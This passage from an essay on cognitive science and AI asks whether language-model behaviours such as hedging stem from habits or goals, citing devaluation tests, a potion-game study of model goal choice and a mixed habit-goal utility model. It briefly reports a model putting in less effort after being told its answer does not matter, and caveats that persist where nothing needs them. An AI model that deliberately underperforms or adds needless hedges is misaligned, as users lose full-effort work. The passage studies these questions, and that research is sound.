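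The score is weaker evidence about habits. A habit that happened to produce good towers would score 1, and a low score could mean that the model was following another objective, such as keeping its output short. Everitt and colleagues note that they measured only the goal in the prompt. In an experiment that resembles devaluation, they told Gemini 2.0 Flash that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", and its performance fell. As with the penalty for caveats, the sentence may have worked as an instruction to make less effort.

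The goals that models choose for themselves look more repetitive than people's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. After some practice, each player had 144 turns to choose one of six potions and guess its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. A surprise test at the end covered all the potions.

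People chose the same potion as on the previous turn 54% of the time and an easier, two-ingredient potion 61% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B did both more often. Three of the five models also tended to choose the first potion on the list. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed correctly more often than people during the game but did worse in the test, because they had kept making potions they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception. It repeated potions about as often as people did and scored nearly perfectly on the ones it had practised.

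Repeating a known recipe could be a habit, but it would also be a sensible way to pursue a goal of succeeding on every turn, since the instructions didn't tell the models that knowledge of the other recipes would count. The preference for the first potion looks more like a response bias, because position doesn't affect success. Molinaro and colleagues could separate the explanations for repetition by announcing halfway through that the favourite potion had become worthless. A model whose goal was useful success would then switch to another.

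### Objections to the distinction

A habit can begin as a means to a goal, but outcome devaluation tests only what controls the behaviour now. An overtrained rat first pressed the lever for food. If it keeps pressing after it has come to avoid that food, it is no longer pressing to get it. Similarly, a model's caveats may have become common because raters preferred cautious answers, but that history doesn't show that a hedge still serves the purpose that produced it. The original purpose may also have belonged only to the raters, as with figures such as "not X but Y" that turn up where nothing needs correcting.

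The contrast may also be one of degree. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built simulated people whose actions depend on both kinds of control. Each possible action gets a score

U = w · Q + (1 − w) · H

where Q is how well the action serves the goal, H is the strength of the habit and w is the weight on goals. Suppose a plain answer has a Q of 0.9 and an H of 0, while a hedged one has a Q of 0.4 and an H of 0.8. If w is 0.7, the plain answer wins by 0.63 to 0.52. If w is 0.5, the hedged answer wins by 0.60 to 0.45. Neither agent acts purely from habit or purely for a goal.

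This design is meant to imitate people, so it isn't evidence that language models contain two such controllers. Devaluation tests can still handle behaviour that mixes habits and goals if researchers report the size of the change. If hedging fell from 60% to 45% after devaluation and from 60% to 58% after a control sentence, about 13 percentage points of the hedging would depend on the outcome. The rest could come from habit, another goal or a devaluation that didn't fully work.

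Behaviourists can accept the distinction between habits and goals, because what a model does after an outcome loses its value is also behaviour. If two models hedge equally often today but respond differently to devaluation, they have different dispositions even on a behaviourist account. This answers the more basic objection that talk of goals can mean nothing more than steady behaviour. Ward and colleagues take a behaviourist view of this kind and ascribe beliefs and intentions from inputs and outputs alone. Studies that infer utilities from a model's choices also need no claim about what happens inside it.

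The remaining disagreement is about models that respond alike in every test anyone has run. A behaviourist would say that they have the same goals. Schulz and Scheuber would still want to intervene on the mechanism, and Järviniemi and colleagues, whose own method is behaviourist, think researchers will eventually have to model how a system makes decisions. Studying the mechanism has a practical advantage, because tests cover a limited number of situations, and two mechanisms that produce the same responses in all of them may produce different responses in the next. For hedging, the argument is premature because most of the behavioural tests in the table have yet to be run.
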